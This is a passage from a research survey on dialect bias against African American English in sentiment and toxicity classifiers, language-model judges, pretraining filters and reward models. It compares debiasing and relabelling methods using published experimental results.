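Removing dialect information is likely to damage a sentiment classifier when its training set is skewed. At r = 0.8, a tweet's sentiment alone is enough to guess its dialect correctly 80 percent of the time, so a method that makes dialect unpredictable must also remove information about sentiment.

Matching averages has this problem. At r = 0.95, nearly all the AAE tweets are happy and nearly all the SAE tweets are sad, so the difference between the two averages is largely the difference between happy and sad. Adding this difference to every SAE tweet makes sad SAE tweets look happier. At r = 0.5, both groups have the same mix of happy and sad tweets, and the shift did not reduce accuracy.

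Ravfogel and colleagues tried to avoid this by fitting each dialect classifier only to happy tweets or only to sad ones, with the mood chosen at random in each round. Among tweets of the same mood, mood is of little use for predicting dialect. But each round deletes a direction that carries information about dialect, and that direction can also carry some information about mood.

Shao and colleagues' spectral method deletes far fewer directions. It calculates how each number in the representation varies with the dialect tag, then uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into its main directions, to find the directions that vary most with dialect. With two dialects, it deletes at most two directions. The calculation took 0.37 seconds on Moji, compared with 100 minutes for nullspace projection.

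| Ratio r | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

This is the clearest support for the causal account among the removal experiments. The test set was balanced and accuracy didn't fall, so damage to the classifier can't explain the smaller gaps. Most of the increase in the gap from r = 0.5 to r = 0.8 disappeared, although the sentiment classifier's training data were as skewed as before. The result held when Shao and colleagues used dialect tags for only 5,000 of the tweets, with a gap of 0.17 and accuracy of 0.71 at r = 0.8.

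The two deleted directions probably also held some information about mood. If deleting them had removed only the shortcut, accuracy at r = 0.8 should have risen towards 0.76, the level that Shen and colleagues reached by reweighting data with the same skew. It stayed at 0.72.

Shao and colleagues also tried two nonlinear versions of their method on balanced data. The gaps fell only from 0.14 to 0.13 and from 0.15 to 0.12, so nonlinear traces of dialect probably don't explain much of the gap that remains after balancing either.

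### Nonlinear erasure

Linear methods can leave most of the dialect information in place. In tests on AAE and SAE tweets, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that a classifier could identify the dialect from the original representations 88.0 percent of the time. After LEACE, a linear method that changes the representations as little as possible, the figure was still 84.5 percent. Two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, cut it to 53.7 percent, while the main-task score fell only from 75.8 to 73.9. Applying them repeatedly removed little more dialect information but lowered the main-task score to about 66.

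The gap between dialects in how often they received each label fell from 0.26 to 0.17 with LEACE, to 0.06 with FaRM and to 0.04 with KRaM. This gap measures demographic parity, so it can't show whether the errors became more equal.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also uses tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection as a benchmark. In its sentiment data, 36.9 percent of the tweets are AAE and 54.6 percent are happy, but those totals do not show how strongly dialect and mood are correlated. No erasure study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the Moji experiment at several ratios. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* instead uses steering to make language models continue AAE text in AAE, and warns that reversing the steering direction could amplify the bias.

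### Penalising unequal treatment

Subramanian and colleagues left dialect in the data and added a penalty, or regulariser, to the training loss:

penalty = ρ × sum over dialects of ‖average output for the dialect − average output for all tweets‖²

A larger ρ penalizes the classifier more for giving one dialect happier scores than the other. On a balanced test set, this penalty kept the gap between the dialects' scores small at every ratio.

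| Ratio r | F-score, unmodified | F-score, with penalty | Gap, unmodified | Gap, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

These gaps are smaller than those that remained after balanced training alone, and the F-score barely changed. Subramanian and colleagues describe the penalty as encouraging equalized odds, but the formula doesn't use the true labels and is closer to demographic parity. On the 80:20 training set, it would penalise even a perfect classifier. In the idealised example, forcing the averages to be exactly equal would produce a gap of about 0.26 in the opposite direction.

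The method works because a moderate penalty can cancel the shortcut without reversing it. Subramanian and colleagues tried many values of ρ and, among the models that scored at least as well as nullspace projection, picked the one with the smallest gap. To find the right strength, a developer needs enough labelled tweets in all four combinations of dialect and label to measure the gap, but toxicity corpora have very few harmless AAE tweets.

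Shen and colleagues' penalty compares the dialects within each label, so it doesn't punish a perfect classifier:

penalty = λ × sum over labels and dialects of |average loss for the label in the dialect − average loss for the label|

In effect, this gives more weight to whichever dialect the classifier is handling worse and adjusts that weighting during training. At r = 0.8, it cut the gap from 0.40 to 0.11 and raised accuracy from 72.1 to 75.0 percent. Fixed reweighting left a slightly larger gap (0.15) but was more accurate (76.2 percent).

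This penalty doesn't require the classifier to lose its information about dialect. The chest X-ray study likewise found small differences in error between groups in models whose output still revealed patients' demographics. Low leakage is therefore not necessary for equal errors. It also doesn't show that the classifier still works, given what happened to nullspace projection in Shao and colleagues' tests.

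## What if the labels themselves are biased?

Balancing the data, removing dialect information and penalising unequal errors all take the annotators' labels as correct. If annotators called a friendly AAE tweet toxic, none of these methods changes its label.

A hypothetical training set has 4,000 tweets, with 1,000 in each combination of dialect and label. The annotators labeled every SAE tweet correctly, but 400 of the 1,000 AAE tweets they labeled toxic are harmless.

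| Dialect and annotators' label | Tweets | Actually toxic | Actually harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE, toxic | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| AAE, harmless | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| SAE, toxic | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| SAE, harmless | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Although the correlation between dialect and label is zero, a classifier that reproduces these labels perfectly will flag 400 of the 1,400 harmless AAE tweets, a false positive rate of 29 percent, and none of the harmless SAE tweets. Reweighting can't fix this, because it gives all tweets with the same dialect and label the same weight, whether the label is right or wrong.

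Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, put the difference between selection bias and label bias in mathematical form. In their model of selection bias, the way texts are collected multiplies the odds of a label by a constant for each group, so a developer can undo it by weighting. Label bias instead changes the probabilities. If annotators call a share e of harmless AAE tweets toxic, then for an AAE tweet with given wording

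P(labelled toxic) = P(toxic) + e × (1 − P(toxic))

In the example, e is 400/1,400, or about 0.29. An AAE tweet with a 30 percent chance of being toxic has a 50 percent chance of being labelled toxic. A classifier that flags tweets with more than a 50 percent chance of being labelled toxic would in effect flag AAE tweets with more than a 30 percent chance of being toxic.

In this model, the mistakes fall at random on harmless AAE tweets, so a developer who knew e could compensate with a higher cut-off for AAE. Real annotators are more likely to mislabel tweets that contain particular phrases, such as "his ass". A classifier trained on their labels may then score a friendly tweet containing the phrase above a real insult without it, and no cut-off can correct that. Someone has to correct the specific labels that are wrong, as Favier and colleagues also point out for biased medical data.

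### Changing labels on purpose

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured what wrong labels do. They used five datasets of personal records and two of medical images. In the training data, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and they left the test labels alone. For toxicity, the equivalent is labelling harmless AAE tweets toxic. They also tried leaving the group out of the training data. These are the TPR gaps in four of their eight comparisons:

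| Prediction and groups | No labels changed | 20% changed | All changed | Group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women and men | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Chest disease, women and men | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Skin condition, dark and light skin | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Employment, ethnic groups | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Wrong labels generally led to a larger gap than missing examples did. In six of the eight comparisons, the gap was smaller when the training data left the group out altogether than when 20 percent of the labels were changed, though most of these differences were within the variation between runs. Adding AAE tweets to a corpus could therefore widen the gap if the same annotators label them.

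The effect was largest where other features almost identified the group, and small in the employment data, where they didn't. Dialect is fairly easy to recognise in tweets, so biased toxicity labels could have a large effect. However, changing one group's labels also changes the correlation between group and label, so the experiment does not separate the effect of biased labels from the effect of that correlation.

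### Filtering the Founta corpus

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues first tried to reduce bias by selecting training tweets automatically, then by correcting labels. They removed spam from the Founta corpus and merged "abusive" and "hateful" into one toxic class, leaving 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets. They trained the language model RoBERTa on several versions of this corpus.

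Their two filters, AFLite and DataMaps, identify tweets that are easy to classify, on the theory that a superficial cue often makes them easy. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on different parts of the data and discards the tweets that most of them classify correctly. DataMaps records how confident one classifier is in each tweet's label over the course of training. Tweets with consistently high confidence are "easy", those with low confidence are "hard", and those whose confidence varies a lot are "ambiguous". Each filtered set contained a third of the training tweets, with the same proportion of toxic tweets as the original data.

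| Training set | Correlation of AAE with toxic label | FPR on AAE tweets (%) | F-score | African American authors' tweets flagged (%) | White authors' tweets flagged (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 16.8 | 92.3 | 12.6 | 7.2 | 1.74 |
| Random third | 0.40 | 16.7 | 92.2 | 13.2 | 8.3 | 1.60 |
| AFLite | 0.36 | 16.8 | 91.9 | 11.6 | 7.3 | 1.59 |
| Ambiguous | 0.30 | 16.0 | 92.5 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 1.80 |
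| Hard | 0.29 | 13.7 | 92.6 | 11.7 | 6.4 | 1.84 |
| Easy | 0.53 | 19.5 | 91.9 | 16.3 | 8.5 | 1.94 |
| Relabelled | 0.35 | 12.7 | 91.6 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 1.53 |

The false positive rates and F-scores come from the corpus's own test tweets. The last three columns come from 12,000 tweets in the survey collection that Sap and colleagues used in 2019.

Among the filtered sets, the false positive rate is lowest where the correlation is weakest and highest where it is strongest, but the pattern is not consistent. AFLite lowered the correlation to 0.36 without changing the false positive rate. The ambiguous set had almost the same correlation as the hard set, yet its rate fell by less than one point. The easy set's rate is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so its difference from the original may be due to chance.

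The filters selected tweets by difficulty, which also changed more than the correlation, so this is not a controlled experiment like those on Moji. Swearing had a stronger correlation with toxicity in the easy set than in the original (0.77 against 0.67), but the classifier trained on the easy set wrongly flagged slightly fewer tweets with swear words (60.3 percent against 64.7). Zhou and colleagues conclude that weaker associations in the data do not necessarily produce a less biased model.

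The classifier trained on the hard set did well on AAE tweets but not on the comparison by race. It flagged fewer tweets from both groups, but the difference between the two groups' flagging rates stayed at about 5 percentage points, so the ratio of those rates rose from 1.74 to 1.84.

Filtering worked even less well on the Davidson corpus. The easy half of its tweets was 99.7 percent toxic, and in the hard half the correlation between AAE and toxicity rose from 0.41 to 0.44.

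Zhou and colleagues also left the Founta corpus intact and changed the training method. They trained the classifier together with a second one that saw only each tweet's dialect probabilities. Because the second classifier already supplied whatever dialect revealed about the label, training put less pressure on the main one to learn it. They discarded the second classifier after training. The method reduced the false positive rate on AAE tweets only from 16.8 to 16.1 percent. When the second classifier saw only swear words instead, the rate for tweets with swearing fell from 64.7 to 43.7 percent, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2 to 89.7 percent.

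### Relabelling through translation

When Zhou and colleagues read some of the test tweets, they found many that seemed to have the wrong label. In one, the writer complained about being so annoying that "I even piss myself off", and annotators had labelled it toxic. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried correcting the labels of AAE tweets in the training data:

1. They gave GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, four AAE sentences with versions in white-aligned English. One pair was "I saw his ass yesterday" and "I saw him yesterday".
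2. They added an AAE tweet that annotators had labelled toxic, and GPT-3 rewrote it in white-aligned English.
3. Two classifiers judged the rewritten tweet. One had learned from the original corpus and the other from rewritten tweets.
4. If either classifier found the rewritten tweet non-toxic, the original tweet's label changed to non-toxic.

This changed 954 of 8,260 toxic labels, or 12 percent. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84 percent of them on average. At that rate, about 800 of the changes were right and 150 wrong. They did not report a similar check of the unchanged labels.

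The classifier trained on the relabelled data had the lowest false positive rate on AAE tweets, 12.7 percent. The correlation between AAE and toxicity in that data was still 0.35, almost the same as after AFLite, but the classifier trained on the AFLite-filtered data had a rate of 16.8 percent. A straight line fitted to the other six training sets predicts a rate of about 16 percent at that correlation. The false positive rate therefore seems to depend on which labels change as well as on how far the correlation falls. Relabelling also increased the number of AAE tweets marked harmless by 954, which may itself have lowered the rate.

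The results by race are less clear. The ratio fell from 1.74 to 1.53, but training on a random third of the original tweets had already lowered it to 1.60. If the 12,000 tweets had the same racial mix as the survey, about 1,100 were by African American authors, and the relabelled classifier flagged only about 22 fewer of them than the original one.

The method assumes that a tweet and its translation should have the same label. But GPT-3 often changed the vocabulary more than the dialect. It turned "Retweet if you fuck with this" into "Retweet if you like this", and in another tweet it replaced the "-a" spelling of the n-word with "guy". Both tweets got a non-toxic label. In "oh fucking hell take a day off man", GPT-3 kept the swearing, and the label remained toxic. So the procedure partly corrected a penalty for particular words, and only when GPT-3 happened to remove them.

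Zhou and colleagues strongly warn against using this method in practice. GPT-3 had probably seen few varieties of AAE, and language models sometimes produce toxic text, which could make some translations more toxic than the originals. They recommend translations written by people. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* includes a check that Zhou and colleagues' experiment lacked. Annotators first state whether they speak AAE, then judge whether the SAE version of a tweet keeps all, part or none of its meaning.

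Relabelling AAE tweets does not remove other biases from a corpus. In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) tested several classifiers, including one that Zhou and colleagues had released. They inserted the names of seven groups into the same 333 sentence templates and compared the scores. Zhou and colleagues' classifier had the largest bias. On average, it scored a sentence about Black people 33.9 percentage points above the median for the same sentence across all seven groups.

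### Testing against the same biased labels

A fairer classifier can look worse if the test labels have the same bias as the training labels. Suppose the 4,000 invented tweets above are a test set. One classifier copies the annotators' labels, and another is always right.

| | Copies the annotators | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by the annotators' labels | 100% | 90% |
| Actual accuracy | 90% | 100% |
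| TPR for toxic AAE and SAE tweets, by the annotators' labels | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.60 and 1.00 |
| Actual FPR for AAE and SAE tweets | 0.29 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The perfect classifier is less accurate than the biased one when both are scored against the annotators' labels, and it has a TPR gap of 0.40 while the biased one has no gap. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that measures such as equal false positive rates assume that the test set's labels are true. It adds that papers often acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias.

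For this reason, Zhou and colleagues call their F-scores "not fully reliable". Relabelling lowered the F-score by 0.7 points. The 954 changed labels make up about 1 percent of the corpus. If 1 percent of the test tweets had the same kind of wrong label, a classifier that got all of them right could lose more than a full point when scored against the original labels. The drop is therefore no evidence that the classifier got worse.

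Zhou and colleagues' false positive rate, like the rates in Sap and colleagues' 2019 tests, excludes friendly AAE tweets that annotators labelled toxic. It therefore does not improve when the classifier trained on relabelled data correctly marks one of these tweets as non-toxic.

The best test is to train on biased labels and evaluate on better ones. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) did this with data on 856 school students. It trained models on people's predictions of how the students would do, then tested the models against both those predictions and the actual results. Reducing bias lowered accuracy when measured against the predictions but raised it when measured against the actual results. The dataset is small, and the actual results may also be somewhat biased.

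Toxicity can't be measured independently of human judgment, so better test labels have to come from better-informed annotators. The test set could be fairly small. With 400 harmless AAE tweets, a false positive rate of 15 percent would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

### Who should label the tweets?

In their study of annotators' attitudes, Sap and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators who speak AAE or know that its markers are not inherently toxic, or giving annotators this information, as in the 2019 experiment. Selecting annotators by race alone may not be enough, because Black and white annotators in that study did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE posts.

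The same study compared annotators' ratings with Perspective's scores. For AAE posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators who believe in one correct form of English than with those of other annotators, a difference of 0.14. The correlation was also 0.08 higher for white annotators than for Black annotators, but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

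Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, gave the same online comments to American raters who were African American, LGBTQ, or neither. The raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on the toxicity labels they chose. To join, raters had to answer at least 75 percent of the screening questions correctly. Such a test can exclude people whose judgement differs from the usual one, so Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous examples about the groups they were studying out of the questions.

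*ModelCitizens* tested whether such differences affect a trained classifier. Members of the targeted group and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 percent of its posts. The researchers trained the same language model on each set of labels and tested it on 669 posts, treating the group members' labels as correct. Accuracy was 75.2 percent with group members' training labels, 72.3 percent with outsiders' labels, and 74.9 percent with a majority vote of both, which is about two posts below the best result. The effect for dialect could be larger or smaller.

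Members of a group also disagree with one another. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, argues that neither majority votes nor a division into insiders and outsiders captures the range of views within a community. One alternative is to keep every annotator's vote. If a share q of annotators call a tweet toxic and the classifier gives it a probability p of being toxic, the loss is

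−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p equals q, so the classifier learns to score a tweet 0.6 if three of its five annotators voted "toxic". Training on the majority vote would push the score towards 1. But if all five annotators misread a friendly AAE tweet as toxic, q is 1 and keeping the votes makes no difference. The annotators have to include people who understand the tweet. Sap and colleagues also suggest predicting how people with different identities or beliefs would rate a text, but a platform would still have to decide whose view should count.

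### Teaching a classifier about dialect

In *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024) tried to reduce bias without changing any labels. They trained one model to recognise both AAE and offensive language, hoping it would learn to tell them apart.

The researchers used about 45,000 online posts with labels for five aspects of biased language, including whether a post is offensive, whether the offence is intentional and whether it is lewd. The posts had no dialect labels, so they added them with a classifier trained on Blodgett and colleagues' tweets. On a balanced test set, this classifier found 74 percent of the AAE tweets, and 80 percent of the tweets it labelled AAE were AAE. The main model has one shared encoder and a separate output layer for each task. Training alternates between the tasks, and each task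 updates the shared encoder.

| Tasks learned together | FPR for offensiveness, AAE (%) | FPR for offensiveness, other posts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness only | 37.2 | 19.0 |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 35.4 | 19.3 |
| All five aspects | 33.1 | 18.1 |
| All five aspects and dialect | 35.3 | 18.9 |

Training the model on dialect as well as offensiveness helped slightly. Training it on all five aspects helped more, but adding dialect to those five cancelled most of the improvement for AAE. Even in the best case, the false positive rate for AAE was almost twice the rate for other posts.

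One possible reason is that an encoder trained to recognise dialect makes dialect easier to use as evidence, as the dialect tag did on skewed Moji data. Spliethöver and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes unbiased labels, so the model would learn any mistakes annotators made about AAE.

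## Does the same explanation hold for pretrained language models?

Developers often build text classifiers on a pretrained language model such as BERT or RoBERTa. During pretraining, the model's weights are set by training it to predict missing words in a huge amount of ordinary text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to fit a much smaller set of labelled examples. An association between AAE and toxicity could enter at either stage. When someone asks a general-purpose chat model to label a text, there is no fine-tuning for the task, so a skewed set of labelled tweets can't be the direct cause of a disparity.

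### Changing pretraining and labelled data separately

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested which stage of training predicts bias in the finished classifier. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks, predicting people's occupations from more than 400,000 short biographies with the pronouns removed, and recognising toxic comments in the Wikipedia dataset that Dixon and colleagues had tried to balance.

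To measure bias before fine-tuning, they checked how strongly RoBERTa associated "he" and "she" with each occupation, and how negative its completions were for sentences about people from different groups. To measure it after fine-tuning, they compared true positive rates between biographies that had originally used "he" and those that had used "she", and false positive rates for comments mentioning each of 50 identity terms.

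The researchers changed what the model had learned in pretraining by replacing its weights with random ones, adding noise to its word representations, or subtracting the part of those representations that carried the bias. They changed the labelled data by balancing the pronouns within each occupation or deleting comments that contained identity terms.

The changes to pretraining made little difference to the occupation classifier. However strongly Steed and colleagues applied the correction, it was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography that had used "he" as from one that had used "she". After the random changes, bias across occupations still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern. For toxicity, the correlation was 0.64. The typical toxicity bias fell modestly, but the largest biases, such as that against "gay", did not. The toxicity result is harder to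 interpret because the classifier without pretraining was only 67.4 percent accurate, compared with 94.3 percent for the pretrained one.

A regression across all versions of the classifiers also linked bias more strongly to the labelled data than to pretraining. A 10 percent rise in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was associated with a 6.5 percent rise in the ratio of the true positive rates. A reduction in the pretrained association as large as the one the correction produced for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5 percent in that ratio. For toxicity, the effects of the two stages were closer in size. A 10 percent rise in toxic mentions of a group was associated with a 6.3 percent rise in its false positive rate, compared with 3.7 percent for a rise of one standard deviation in the negativity of RoBERTa's completions.

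If the labelled data cause the bias, changing them should reduce it, but it often did not. After balancing, the bias across occupations correlated at 0.94 with the original, so the same occupations remained the most skewed, though the correlation would be just as high if every gap had halved. Steed and colleagues describe the bias as relatively stable. However, Han, Baldwin and Cohn cut the average gap by about 40 percent on the same collection of biographies when they balanced each occupation by downsampling.

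Deleting every comment that mentioned an identity term removed the original pattern of bias only in the model without pretraining. In the pretrained model, RoBERTa, the bias after the deletion still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern. RoBERTa labelled the single word "gay" toxic, and Steed and colleagues suspect that it learned this from pejorative uses on the web.

Deleting a group's comments leaves a pretrained model with no examples to correct an association it learned earlier. Dixon and colleagues instead added harmless comments, which provide such examples. The difference matters for AAE because toxicity corpora contain so few harmless AAE tweets. But Steed and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to bias against AAE, which a classifier has to recognise from many features at once rather than from a single word.

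The controlled sentiment experiments are more direct evidence about dialect. DeepMoji and Llama 2 were both pretrained, but the gap still grew as researchers strengthened the correlation between dialect and sentiment in the labelled tweets. Pretraining therefore does not stop a classifier from learning the correlation, and it may add its own bias.

Training before the final task can also reduce bias. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first fine-tuned a language model with a bias-reducing objective, then gave it a new final layer and fine-tuned it on another task without that objective. Some of the reduction in bias carried over to the new task. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their own results, because in both cases fine-tuning partly overwrites what the model learned in pretraining.

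### Language models as judges

Prompting gives a model a task in words without changing its weights. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that a model's existing biases usually persist under prompting. When the task was to identify whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation between the original gender bias and the bias after prompting was at least 0.94. In question answering, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion. These figures do not cover dialect. None of the prompts meant to reduce bias did so consistently.

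*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* compared how six models labeled 17,479 AAE tweets and SAE versions of the same tweets written by Google's Gemini. The models were Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, Phi-3-Medium-14B, Phi-4-14B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, and each was asked whether the tweets were positive, negative or neutral. The two versions got different labels in 15 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the model.

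Some labels could have changed because the translation altered the meaning. To check this, Gemini translated each SAE version back into AAE, and the study calculated

P(AAE and SAE labels match | labels of the original and back-translated AAE match)

This calculation used only tweets with back-translations that native speakers had judged natural. The result for Gemma-3 was 86.6 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for all pairs, so mistranslation seems to explain little of the disagreement.

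Gemma-3's figures also allow a rough estimate of how often its label changes when only the wording changes. It gave all three versions of a tweet the same label 84.4 percent of the time. Dividing that by 86.6 percent suggests that the two AAE versions got the same label about 97 percent of the time, far more often than the AAE and SAE versions did. The estimate combines different samples, and a back-translation may stay closer to the original wording than an SAE version does. Even so, it suggests that Gemma-3 responds to something about the dialect and not just to any rewording.

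A changed label does not show which version the model labelled correctly, or whether the AAE version received the more negative label. A model could change many labels in both directions without rating AAE more negatively on average. Because these were sentiment labels, they also do not show how often the same models would flag harmless AAE as toxic.

Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, did ask for toxicity ratings. They used rules to rewrite English statements in ten dialects, and gave them to three fairly small models: Aya-23, Phi-3 Mini and a version of Mistral NeMo. Their measure of consistency is

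1 − average |accuracy in standard English − accuracy in the dialect|

The scores for English ranged from 96.1 to 97.8 percent. Equal accuracy can still come with very unequal false positive rates, as in the invented example at the start. Averaging over ten dialects can also hide a problem in one of them. The models agreed with human ratings only about half the time across all the languages in the study, so their consistency is weak evidence that they were right.

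Some platforms use guard models, which are language models built to screen content. Sabadin and colleagues tested two current guard models and three other systems, but compared eleven languages instead of dialects of English. They also describe an earlier test of two fine-tuned language models and two commercial services on harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. Accuracy was about 18 to 40 percent, although the same systems classified harmless profanity almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues think the training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. This is the same explanation as for AAE tweets, but the test did not vary the training data.

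A model can also treat AAE as less risky than SAE. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B the beginnings of 2,219 passages about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. The models almost never refused when the instruction was in AAE, but refused more often when the user wrote in SAE and said he was Black. The responses to AAE instructions were also closer to the original Wikipedia text, but more negative, especially about religion and politics.

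If these models treated AAE itself as a sign of harm, they should have refused AAE requests more often. But Haq and Saldías used a single AAE instruction, which began with "Yo" and asked for a "quick lil'" response, while the SAE one was a plain command. They didn't test an equally casual SAE version, so informality may explain part of the difference. Refusing a request also differs from labelling someone else's tweet.

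### Negative associations with AAE

Much of the recent work follows Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who gave language models sentences with the same meaning in AAE and SAE and compared the probabilities of adjectives that might follow. They adapted the method from linguistic experiments in which people hear similar messages in different varieties and rate the speakers. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes and extends their study.

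Most of the models associated AAE with adjectives that were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s. The adjectives were more favourable when a prompt named the race. Neither making the models larger nor training them on human feedback reduced the negative association with AAE. Training on human feedback also widened the difference between what the models associated with the dialect and what they associated with the named group.

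Abdullah and Orji repeated the test on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 260 AAE tweets and adjectives relevant to housing. They asked the models to describe a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and calculated for each adjective

q = log-probability after the AAE text − log-probability after the SAE text

with an adjustment for the adjective's length. For a short adjective that the model treats as one unit, a q of 0.1 means that it is about 11 percent more likely after AAE. All ten models associated AAE with more negative adjectives than SAE, so the pattern has persisted in newer models.

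Abdullah and Orji also tested two varieties from Nigeria. Nigerian Pidgin, an everyday variety that many people look down on, got the most negative adjectives overall. Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige, did better than SAE for tenants but worse in more personal settings. Abdullah and Orji favour attitudes in the pretraining text as the explanation, since these could account for the penalties for both AAE and Pidgin, while a skewed set of labelled AAE tweets could hardly explain the one for Pidgin. But they measured only the models' probabilities and did not trace them to particular data. The Nigerian versions were also written by a language model.

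Hofmann and colleagues took AAE tweets and SAE translations from the same collection of 2,019 pairs that Abdullah and Orji used. If the translators toned down the swearing or made the tweets more formal, some of the dialect effect measured in both studies would come from those changes. Also, a model that gives "messy" a higher probability after an AAE tweet will not necessarily label the tweet toxic.

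### Filters on pretraining data

Pretraining text has no toxicity labels, but developers often use classifiers to decide which pages to keep. If such a classifier was trained on a corpus like Founta's, the correlation between AAE and toxic labels could bias that decision.

Deas and colleagues examined 12 collections of pretraining text. They estimated that AAE made up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in 11 of them, and even less in the other, a collection of educational pages. These figures are rough because the model they used to detect dialect makes many mistakes on web pages.

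The effect of word lists is clearest in C4. One version of C4 leaves out pages that contain a word from a list of banned terms, and another keeps them. The filter cuts the total number of documents by about 8 percent, from 395 million to 365 million, but it cuts the number that the dialect model tags as AAE by 37 percent, from 447,032 to 280,604. Many of the lost AAE-tagged pages may contain song lyrics or search terms rather than ordinary AAE.

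Deas and colleagues also ran 16 newer filters, including toxicity, language and quality filters, on web pages that the dialect model had tagged as AAE or SAE with a probability of at least 0.8. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAE pages lower scores on average, making those pages more likely to be removed.

This result may overstate the filters' bias. If most of the pages tagged as AAE were mislabelled, as in C4, a quality filter that worked well should have rejected some of them regardless of dialect. In another test, on texts from known sources, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of spoken AAE higher than AAE tweets and hip hop lyrics. That test had no matching SAE texts, so it cannot show that the filters penalise the dialect itself.

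Removing AAE from pretraining data makes it scarcer but does not create a correlation between AAE and toxicity. A toxicity filter that removes the AAE pages it scores as toxic keeps the ones it scores as harmless, which could even weaken the association between the dialect and toxicity.

A correlation could instead come from the kind of AAE that remains after filtering. About 12 percent of the AAE documents in the filtered version of C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. Native speakers considered 28.9 percent of the AAE texts they checked from this version inappropriate for a language model to generate, and 24.5 percent stereotypical or harmful to AAE speakers. But the annotators agreed little with one another on these questions, and they did not rate SAE texts for comparison.

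Haq and Saldías attribute language models' poor handling of AAE directly to its scarcity in pretraining data. Deas and colleagues measured that scarcity, but its effect is inferred because they studied corpora and filters, not the behaviour of models trained on them.

### Reward models

After pretraining, developers usually train a chat model to produce responses that people prefer. They show annotators pairs of responses, record which one each annotator chooses, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The chat model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In the usual formula,

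P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Suppose two responses differ only in dialect, and annotators choose the SAE one a fraction q of the time. The reward model that best fits their choices scores the SAE response higher by log(q/(1 − q)), which has the same form as the dialect term in the sentiment example. If annotators chose the SAE response 60 percent of the time, it would score 0.41 higher, the same as the shift in log-odds at a stereotyping ratio of 0.6.

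In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for such a bias. They started with 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and used ten grammar rules and ten spelling rules to rewrite the prompts and responses in AAE. They then counted how often each model scored the preferred response higher.

All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE versions, by 4 percentage points on average and at most 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it favoured a response that gave the number.

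Lower accuracy shows that the models handle AAE less well, but not that they prefer SAE. To test for a preference, Mire and colleagues compared the models' scores for the same text in each dialect. Every model scored SAE higher on the rewritten responses, with standardised differences between 0.44 and 1.03. But on 2,365 texts that people had written in AAE and SAE, six models scored SAE significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference.

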